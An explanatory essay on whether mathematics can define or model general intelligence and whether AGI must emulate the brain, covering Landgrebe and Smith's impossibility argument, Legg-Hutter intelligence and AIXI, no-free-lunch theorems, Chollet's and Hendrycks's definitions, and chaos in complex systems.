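# Can mathematics model general intelligence, and must a machine copy the brain to have it?

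## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, unlike programs that do a single job such as playing chess or reading handwriting. People have proposed building one since AI research began in the late 1940s, and others have argued for nearly as long that nobody can. Much of that argument is about two questions. Can mathematics model general intelligence, and must a machine copy the human brain to have it?

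The questions are separate, but one well-known case against AGI depends on answering no to the first and yes to the second. In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system". Such an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They hold that the brain is a complex system and that nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that AGI will always be impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine is.

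Only one of the four possible pairs of answers to these questions rules out AGI, namely that mathematics cannot model the brain and that a machine must copy the brain to be generally intelligent. If some design unlike the brain would also work, AGI would remain an open possibility even if no one could ever model the brain, because engineers would not need the model. If emulation is the only route but the brain can be modelled, AGI becomes a huge job of measurement and engineering, which is roughly how people who pin their hopes on brain scanning see it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, likens the argument against AGI to saying that only a ladder could take us to the moon and that no ladder is long enough. The second premise is true, but the first is false because people went by rocket.

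Refuting a premise shows that this particular proof of impossibility fails, but it does not show that AGI is possible. The "only way" premise is a substantive claim that does not follow from Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, which does not mention the brain. They count a machine as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do.

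### Three jobs for mathematics

Someone who asks whether mathematics can "capture" intelligence might mean defining intelligence exactly, modelling a particular brain with equations that predict what it will do, or building an intelligent system. Chess shows that these are different tasks, though people treat them as one in ordinary talk.

Defining perfect chess takes a few lines. Give each position *p* a value for the player whose turn it is: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a forced loss. Checkmate is worth −1 to the player who suffers it, and stalemate is worth 0. For every other position, the value is

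*v(p)* = the largest value of −*v(p′)*, where *p′* ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one side is bad for the other. A perfect player always chooses a move with the largest value. This completely defines a perfect player without using any information about humans.

A model of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would have to predict his moves, including his habits, his favourite openings and his blunders when short of time. A perfect player would be a poor model of him because it would not make those blunders.

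A chess program plays extremely well, though it falls short of the perfect play that the definition describes and doesn't predict any particular person's moves. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its engineers had no model of his brain and didn't need one.

The "only way" premise is that, for general intelligence, the third job requires the second. Landgrebe and Smith begin by describing AI as the use of mathematics to model, primarily, "the functions of the human brain". Rapaport points out that even this wording allows something other than a brain to perform those functions. He also asks whose brain the engineers would have to model, since there is no generic one. Human ability varies, and he thinks an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range, an observation he credits to his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro.

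Landgrebe and Smith could accept everything said about chess so far, because chess is a narrow skill. They call the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo "stunning" but add that its method works only for a narrow set of problems, in confined settings completely determined by rules. General intelligence is supposed to be different in kind. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say it consists of breadth, or abilities across many domains, and depth, or strong performance within them. They give the chess program as an example of a system that falls short.

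They conclude that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already qualify by that standard. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they also deny that intelligence has to follow the human pattern. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the word "intelligence" invites people to infer a humanlike process behind results that machines reach by other means. Part of this disagreement is about a word whose meaning has shifted as it spread beyond technical papers, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The other part is about whether a machine can be built with broad abilities without modelling human intelligence. Chess shows that this is possible for one skill, but leaves open whether it is possible for a wide range of them.

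### Models, algorithms and the cost of an answer

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules for calculating some of a system's behaviour. The equation *d* = ½*gt*² models a falling stone. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, it gives a drop of 19.6 metres after two seconds. The equation ignores air resistance, so it is accurate for a stone over that distance but much less accurate for a feather. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on what it is for. Landgrebe and Smith build this into their standard, the "adequate and synoptic" model. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that such a model's predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context that requires them.

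An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. Column addition is an example: add the rightmost digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the one if there is one, then move left and repeat.

A problem is computable if some algorithm solves it, given unlimited time and memory. Addition is computable, but the halting problem is not. This is the problem of finding one algorithm that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such an algorithm, *H*, existed. One could then write a program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *D* then runs for ever if the program stops, and stops if the program runs for ever. Given its own text, *D* would therefore stop if it runs for ever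 and run for ever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result to illustrate the mathematical sense in which they call AGI impossible. The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that handles every case, and it is easy to tell whether many individual programs stop.

A computable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it does not explode as the problem grows. Addition is tractable, since numbers with twice as many digits take about twice as much work. Perfect chess is intractable, even though the formula above gives an algorithm for it, which starts from the finished games and works backwards. The tree of possible games guarantees that a perfect strategy exists, but nobody has found it. The computer scientist Albert Zobrist, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *CSE 472/572,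 Spring 2002* (2002), attributes this to the combinatorics.

An estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supports him. Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. The Spectator's *It's a knockout* explains his reasoning. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 900 possibilities, or roughly 10³. A game of ordinary length has 40 such pairs of moves, which gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A machine that checked a billion billion games every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

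Chess programs avoid this problem by not trying to play perfectly. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed that the machine look a limited number of moves ahead and score each position it reaches with a rough formula. He sketched one version that examines every move to a fixed depth and another that follows only the promising ones. Neither solves chess, but rough scores combined with enough search proved sufficient to beat world champions. So an argument that some ideal is uncomputable or intractable is not, by itself, an argument against a machine that falls short of it, as human players also do.

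### The same result by different steps

Much of the dispute over how closely a machine would have to resemble a brain depends on two words that people often use interchangeably, "simulate" and "emulate." Roughly, Rapaport says that one system simulates another's performance of a task if it produces the same results by any method. It emulates the other if it also does the task in the same way, with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same internal arrangement of data. He treats these as the ends of a spectrum.

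Two programs can sort the list 5, 2, 4, 1 by different steps. The first inserts each number in turn into its place among those already sorted, giving 5, then 2 5, then 2 4 5, then 1 2 4 5. The second splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2 5 and 1 4, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both finish with 1 2 4 5, so someone who saw only the input and output could not tell the programs apart, but someone who watched the intermediate steps could. If emulation requires the same inner steps, the second program simulates the first but does not emulate it. A step-for-step rewrite of the first program in another programming language would emulate it. Rapaport is more guarded and treats sorting as a case that needs further discussion, because it is not obvious what makes two algorithms "the same".

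Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as one entity imitating the behaviour of another, which at first sight requires no more than simulation. Rapaport thinks that "mimicry" also includes the intervening process, and that their usage matches his. This matters to the argument because the more inner detail an emulation has to reproduce, the harder it is to defend the claim that nothing less would be intelligent. Whole brain emulation is a demanding case, since it means emulating one particular brain from measurements of that brain. Deep Blue did not even simulate Kasparov, since it chose good moves that were different from his.

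The neuroscientist David Marr gave a more systematic way to say what two systems share. He at first believed that understanding the brain meant understanding its neurons, the cells that carry its signals. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, in which each of 15 million cells of one type could learn more than 200 patterns. Marr recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that even if the theory was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. Other researchers had found brain cells that seemed to detect hands, but that discovery did not enable anyone to program a hand detector either. He decided that they lacked an account of the task itself.

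Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which one can describe at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds, because the rules that shoppers find fair are the rules of addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. The next level is the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes it as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical material, which in this case is wires and transistors. A clerk with pencil and paper can do the same computation by the same procedure. A register that works in binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, also does addition but uses a different carrying rule.

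In an earlier version, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr counted four levels and called them "nearly independent". Broadly, the problem determines what a system has to compute, and the available hardware determines which mechanisms can do it. Simulation is agreement at the top level, and emulation is agreement at the level of procedure too. Philosophers call the claim that different mechanisms can produce the same mental capacity multiple realisability. Marr's scheme shows what this claim would mean, but not that it is true of intelligence. Marr thought that an explanation of the brain needed every level. The scheme also assumes that the system is processing information, which Landgrebe and Smith deny of most human intelligence. On Simon's reading of them, people get by in the world through various ways of coupling with the systems around them, and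 computation contributes little.

### Neurons and trained networks

Neurons fire brief electrical pulses and affect other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. Synapses differ in strength and in whether they make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Many synapses change strength with experience, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to these changes.

An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this and simplifies it drastically. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁ to *xₙ*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

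*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*)

The weights *w* play a part loosely like that of synaptic strengths, and *b* is one more adjustable number. Training is the process that sets them. The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes an error *L*. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces it:

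*w* ← *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. The program repeats the adjustment over an enormous number of examples. This phase makes systems like ChatGPT effective, according to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of a seminar at which Landgrebe and Smith spoke.

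Engineers do not write the finished weights by hand. In Marr's terms, they choose the task and the hardware, and training produces a procedure that they may be unable to describe. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who wrote the *Nature* comment with Chen, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers can evidently build a system that performs a task without first having a theory of how it will do so.

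## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Perfect chess has an exact definition because the rules specify in advance which positions can arise and what counts as winning. General intelligence is harder to define because it is supposed to include handling tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence*. They summarized informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

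### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each round, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, a good agent will learn over several rounds to guess two instead. They think almost any game, problem or test can be described this way, because whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns a reward.

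An agent's score is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, treated purely as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities some algorithm can work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
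- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, known as the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score itself.

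The weights are needed because *E* is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. Program length gives "simple" an exact meaning. A very short program can print a trillion zeros in a loop, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself.

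Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It does well at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. They are unsure how well a person would score, but suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

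The measure also puts no conditions on what happens inside the agent, so an agent need not resemble a brain to count as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a huge table, and he took this to show that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent uses such a table or a clever algorithm, provided it succeeds.

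### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, which he called AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) divides AIXI's equation into two parts, learning and planning. For learning, AIXI takes every program that could be producing its experience, discards those that conflict with its experience so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. For planning, it calculates the expected reward of each possible action over a number of future steps, assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, observes the result and repeats the process.

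If AIXI looks only one step ahead, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *r*(*q*, *a*), summed over the surviving programs *q*,

where *r*(*q*, *a*) is the reward that program *q* would pay for action *a*. Suppose there are two buttons and only two programs in the running. Under a 3-bit program the left button always pays 1 and the right pays 0, and under a 5-bit program it is the other way round. The left button is worth 1/8 and the right 1/32, so AIXI presses left. If that pays nothing, the 3-bit program is refuted and AIXI presses right from then on. Looking further ahead works much like the chess formula, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do where the chess player assumes the opponent's best reply.

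*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No other agent has a higher average reward, so AIXI's score is the upper limit of the Legg-Hutter measure. An agent built for one environment can still beat AIXI there.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of these will still be running, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether they will ever finish (the halting problem). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved a stronger result. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right value, even though it never knows when it has done so. Standard AIXI is not computable even in that sense, partly because no such program can reliably detect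 when two actions are exactly tied. A suitably defined version can be approached in this way if one accepts an agent whose expected reward falls short of the best by some small amount.

AIXI is uncomputable, but computable agents can score almost as well. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the score in which rewards count for less the later they arrive. An agent that follows a stored table of AIXI's choices for long enough can therefore get arbitrarily close to the top score. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

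Practical approximations give up much more. Checking every possible future is intractable, as it is in chess, so Veness and colleagues sampled some futures instead. They also replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of predictors that look at recent events. They describe this as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI and report encouraging results on various tasks involving chance and hidden information. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without modeling the environment. But according to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in score, so they are mainly of theoretical interest.

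AIXI, much like the formula for *v(p)* in chess, specifies ideal behaviour without supplying a usable method. For anyone who accepts the definition, this refutes the claim that mathematics cannot state what general intelligence is. The equations contain no information about brains or how people think, so they do not bear on Landgrebe and Smith's premise that nobody can model the brain. They also do not show that engineers can build a machine with a high score.

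### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess would describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but in the Legg-Hutter score the length is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

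An example with two environments shows the effect. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A's score is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.119. On a second machine, the two lengths might be reversed.

| Program lengths | Weights | A's score | B's score |
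|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 bits | 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| 5 and 3 bits | 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed in any way.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one wants. They also proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

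Their proof uses a "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has any experience. The proof starts with an arbitrary rule of behaviour and an environment that acts normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment 100 times the weight of all the normal possibilities together. Since the punishing environment looks exactly like the normal ones to an agent that obeys, experience never changes the ratio of 100 to 1. The expected reward for deviating is at most 1/101, because there is only one chance in 101 that the punishment is not real. AIXI will therefore obey the rule as long as the expected reward for obeying is more than 0.01. If the rule predicts every third bit correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI will stick to it and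 do worse than random guessing.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has said what would make a machine natural. One could require the reference machine to have short translations to and from some ordinary computer, but then someone has to choose the ordinary computer. Each reference machine defines its own Legg-Hutter measure, and the mathematics does not determine which one is correct. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, while accepting that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well.

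### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with the mathematician David Wolpert, show why dropping the preference for simplicity and treating all possibilities alike does not work. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees that the first two labels are both 1 and has to predict the third. Exactly two rules fit these labels, 111 and 110. If all eight rules are equally likely, any prediction will be right half the time, however clever the reasoning behind it. For any number of objects, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen when results are averaged evenly over every possible rule.

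A learner can therefore succeed only if it favours some patterns over others before seeing the data and the world tends to contain those patterns. This preference is called its inductive bias, and AIXI's is towards short programs. Some critics have cited the theorems as proof that universal intelligence is impossible, but Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use.

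Whether the theorems limit practical machines depends on what real problems are like. Most conceivable data has no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length have a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that such data is very uncommon in practice, that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have biases well suited to that structure. If so, a single method could do well on many real tasks without contradicting the theorems. But mathematics alone cannot establish that real problems share this structure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for it.

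The theorems do rule out a literal reading of "general". Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that any real system will learn some things better than others and be unacceptably slow at some tasks, and that this applies to people too. An argument that machines lack general intelligence because none could master every possible task would therefore fail, since it would also show that humans lack it.

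Legg and Hutter also describe a result that would count against AGI. Someone might prove that no feasible machine can score above a certain limit and then find that humans score above it. This would show that humans have some uncomputable element that makes a practical difference. In 2007 they knew of no proof of such a limit.

### Objections to reward

Critics have objected most directly to the idea that intelligence consists in collecting reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) grants that this definition is simple and has been fruitful in AI research, but finds that it does not fit the ordinary concept of intelligence well. If the rewards come from outside, the definition suggests a selfish and short-sighted agent. It is also hard to say exactly what the rewards are in practice. Defenders could reply that the reward is internal, such as the reduction of surprise. The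 paper objects that nobody can measure internal rewards directly, so people can use them to explain almost any behaviour after the fact.

The Legg-Hutter measure is less open to the charge of short-sightedness than everyday reward-seeking is, because the score includes all future reward. Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from success on a particular occasion. They imagine a game in which a stranger offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who accepts that one. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. The player who said yes still chose better given the evidence, and the measure reflects this by averaging over many environments.

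Legg and Hutter have more trouble with where reward comes from, since the universe does not supply it. In humans, pain and pleasure arise inside the person, so reward should perhaps belong to the agent. But an agent that fully controlled its own reward could simply set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a framework with a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they put rewards in the environment for convenience. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of AIXI that maximises other measures of value, which need not come from a reward signal. This version no longer depends on reward, but it still treats intelligence as the pursuit of a goal that someone has specified.

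Other critics say the measure leaves out understanding or consciousness. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, the score already includes its effect, and if it never does, it is irrelevant to building capable machines. Their reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks intelligence depends partly on how a system gets its results.

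### Efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much new situations differ from that experience.

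*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly summarises Chollet's definition as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. If two programs with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's full version measures these quantities with the same mathematics of program length that Legg and Hutter use.

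Block's lookup table shows how the two definitions differ. It could get an excellent Legg-Hutter score, but it would show little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because all its skill was there from the start. Chollet also rejects the idea of intelligence in the abstract and ties every measurement to a range of tasks. He wants to compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar basic knowledge, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test along these lines.

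*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. An employer may care only about what a system can do and have little use for such a measure, but someone who wants to know how the system will handle an unfamiliar problem has good reason to ask how it acquired its skills.

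### Human abilities as the yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues give a more concrete standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their measurement on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human ability tests. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory as having three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test AI systems in ten broad areas with adapted human tests and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

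Researchers disagree about how to combine the scores for the ten areas. An ordinary average gives 90% to a system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth. If the tenth area is long-term memory, that system may be useless for many jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* examines other ways of averaging, some of which penalise uneven abilities more heavily. For example, multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give this system zero.

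Legg and Hutter had already objected in 2007 to using human tests for machines. An examiner who gives a person an intelligence test assumes that the person is more than a collection of tricks for answering test questions. A computer might be only such a collection, and could get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. The tests work for people because human abilities tend to be correlated, which may not be true of software. Even a perfect score would not make a machine a model of human intelligence, because the theory classifies what people can do and does not explain how brains do it.

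*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison rather than a mathematical property, because people differ, there is no agreed list of tasks, and humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. Hendrycks and colleagues address the first two points by stipulating a kind of person and a set of tests. This makes their definition usable, though a different choice of person or tests would give a different score.

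Researchers have continued to propose alternatives in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers another framework based on cognitive abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes giving up AGI as a goal and aiming for systems that adapt and specialise. It argues in part that a definition built around humans cannot be general. Definitions based on work are also common. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys often ask about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

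*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what machines can do probably won't reconcile these definitions. It cites the dispute over a 2023 claim by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT, showed "sparks" of AGI. The two sides largely agreed about what the system did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

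The claim that AGI is impossible also depends on the definition. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the claim means that no machine will ever pass a particular set of tests, and a single machine that passed them would refute it. Landgrebe and Smith's standard is that a machine must cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. That standard has no fixed list of tests, so a high score on any one set would not be enough to refute their claim.

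## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI does not depend on how machines score on any set of tests. They argue from the kind of system the brain is and from what mathematics can do with systems of that kind. In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith set the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would have to be at least as intelligent as a human being.
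2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

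The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise too.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had based their argument on conversation alone. They held that an AGI would have to be able to converse, that a computer program has to implement a mathematical model, and that no such model covers how people behave in a dialogue. The book extends this argument to human intelligence as a whole. They kept the core argument in a revised edition of 2025 and defended it against critics this October in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

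They argue that a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm implements a model, so without a model there is nothing to run, however fast the computer is or however much memory it has. They don't appeal to a soul, since they think the brain obeys the laws of physics like everything else. They say that no machine will ever match even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, like an algorithm that solves the halting problem. They mean that nobody can find a solution, and that the obstacle is not a shortage of data, poor hardware or the limits of human brains. They distinguish this from technical impossibility, where today's technology can't do something, and physical impossibility, where doing it would break a law of physics.

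### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A logic system may have a great many parts. A cathedral clock is complicated, but each wheel turns the next in a way that its maker can calculate, so it is not complex in their sense. They ascribe seven properties to complex systems, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises:

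- Their make-up changes. A stock market gains and loses companies, and now and then traders invent a new kind of thing to trade.
- Their parts interact in ways that depend on what kind of part each one is. In a Newtonian system such as the planets, a few quantities such as mass and velocity are enough to work out every interaction. In a living cell, an enzyme takes a phosphate group from the molecule ATP and attaches it to a protein, and the three molecules can't swap roles.
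- All four basic forces of physics act in them together. Astronomers can work out a planet's orbit from gravity alone. In a human body, gravity pulls on the blood while electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry and the nuclear forces act inside the atoms.
- They are non-ergodic, so the average over one long run can differ from the average over all possible runs. A marble that rolls into one of two bowls and stays there never shows an observer what happens in the other.
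- They are driven, which means that a supply of energy keeps them from settling down. A cup of coffee cools to the temperature of the room, but a person who keeps eating does not.
- They depend on context, and the line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, repeats the book's example of how long to pause in a conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner, a cocktail party and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it changes again if the other person looks at his phone.
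- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later, as they do in the weather.

The brain plausibly has most of these properties. It forms new connections, gets energy from food and responds to its surroundings. Simon doubts only that it is chaotic, because neuroscientists still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. Fjelland reports that Landgrebe and Smith also say nobody can model even an archaeum, a primitive single-celled microbe, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it.

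Rapaport has a different worry, that the argument may be circular. Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make predictions that technology can rely on, so they come close to making it true by definition that complex systems have no such model. The premise that the brain is complex would then assume what is in dispute. The list of seven properties could avoid this circularity, since people can check for most of them without first asking whether a model exists. But then Landgrebe and Smith need a further argument that a system with these properties can have no adequate model. Rapaport also points out that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on, reject the idea that complex systems are incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith reply that the word refers there to processes in nature,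 not to computer programs.

### Chaos in a one-line equation

Chaos is the easiest of the seven properties to examine exactly, because some very simple equations have it. A standard example is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *x*ₙ × (1 − *x*ₙ)

With *r* set to 4, a starting value of 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. No step is random, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence.

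To see how errors grow, write *x* as sin²*θ*, where *θ* is an angle. The rule then gives

4 sin²*θ* (1 − sin²*θ*) = 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ* = (2 sin *θ* cos *θ*)² = sin²(2*θ*).

So each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 20 steps, an error of one millionth of a radian is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as large, which is about one radian. Since *x* goes from 0 to 1 as the angle grows by about 1.57 radians, an error that large makes the forecast useless. The table shows two runs, starting at angles of 1 and 1.000001 radians.

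| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7081 | 0.7081 |
| 5 | 0.3041 | 0.3041 |
| 10 | 0.0251 | 0.0248 |
| 15 | 0.8609 | 0.8828 |
| 20 | 0.1092 | 0.9660 |

If the error in a forecast doubles at each step, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

The long-run statistics can still be predicted. From almost any start, repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, so the average of *x* settles at 0.5. The share of steps on which *x* is below 0.1 settles at (2/π) × arcsin(√0.1), or about 20%. These figures hold for both runs in the table, although after step 20 neither run helps predict the other's values.

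Predicting a system therefore requires much more precise knowledge of its starting point than building another of the same kind. A forecaster has to know a run's starting angle to about one part in 10¹⁵ to say where it will be at step 50. A programmer can build such a system with only the one-line rule and any starting number. The new run won't track the old one, but it will behave in the same characteristic way.

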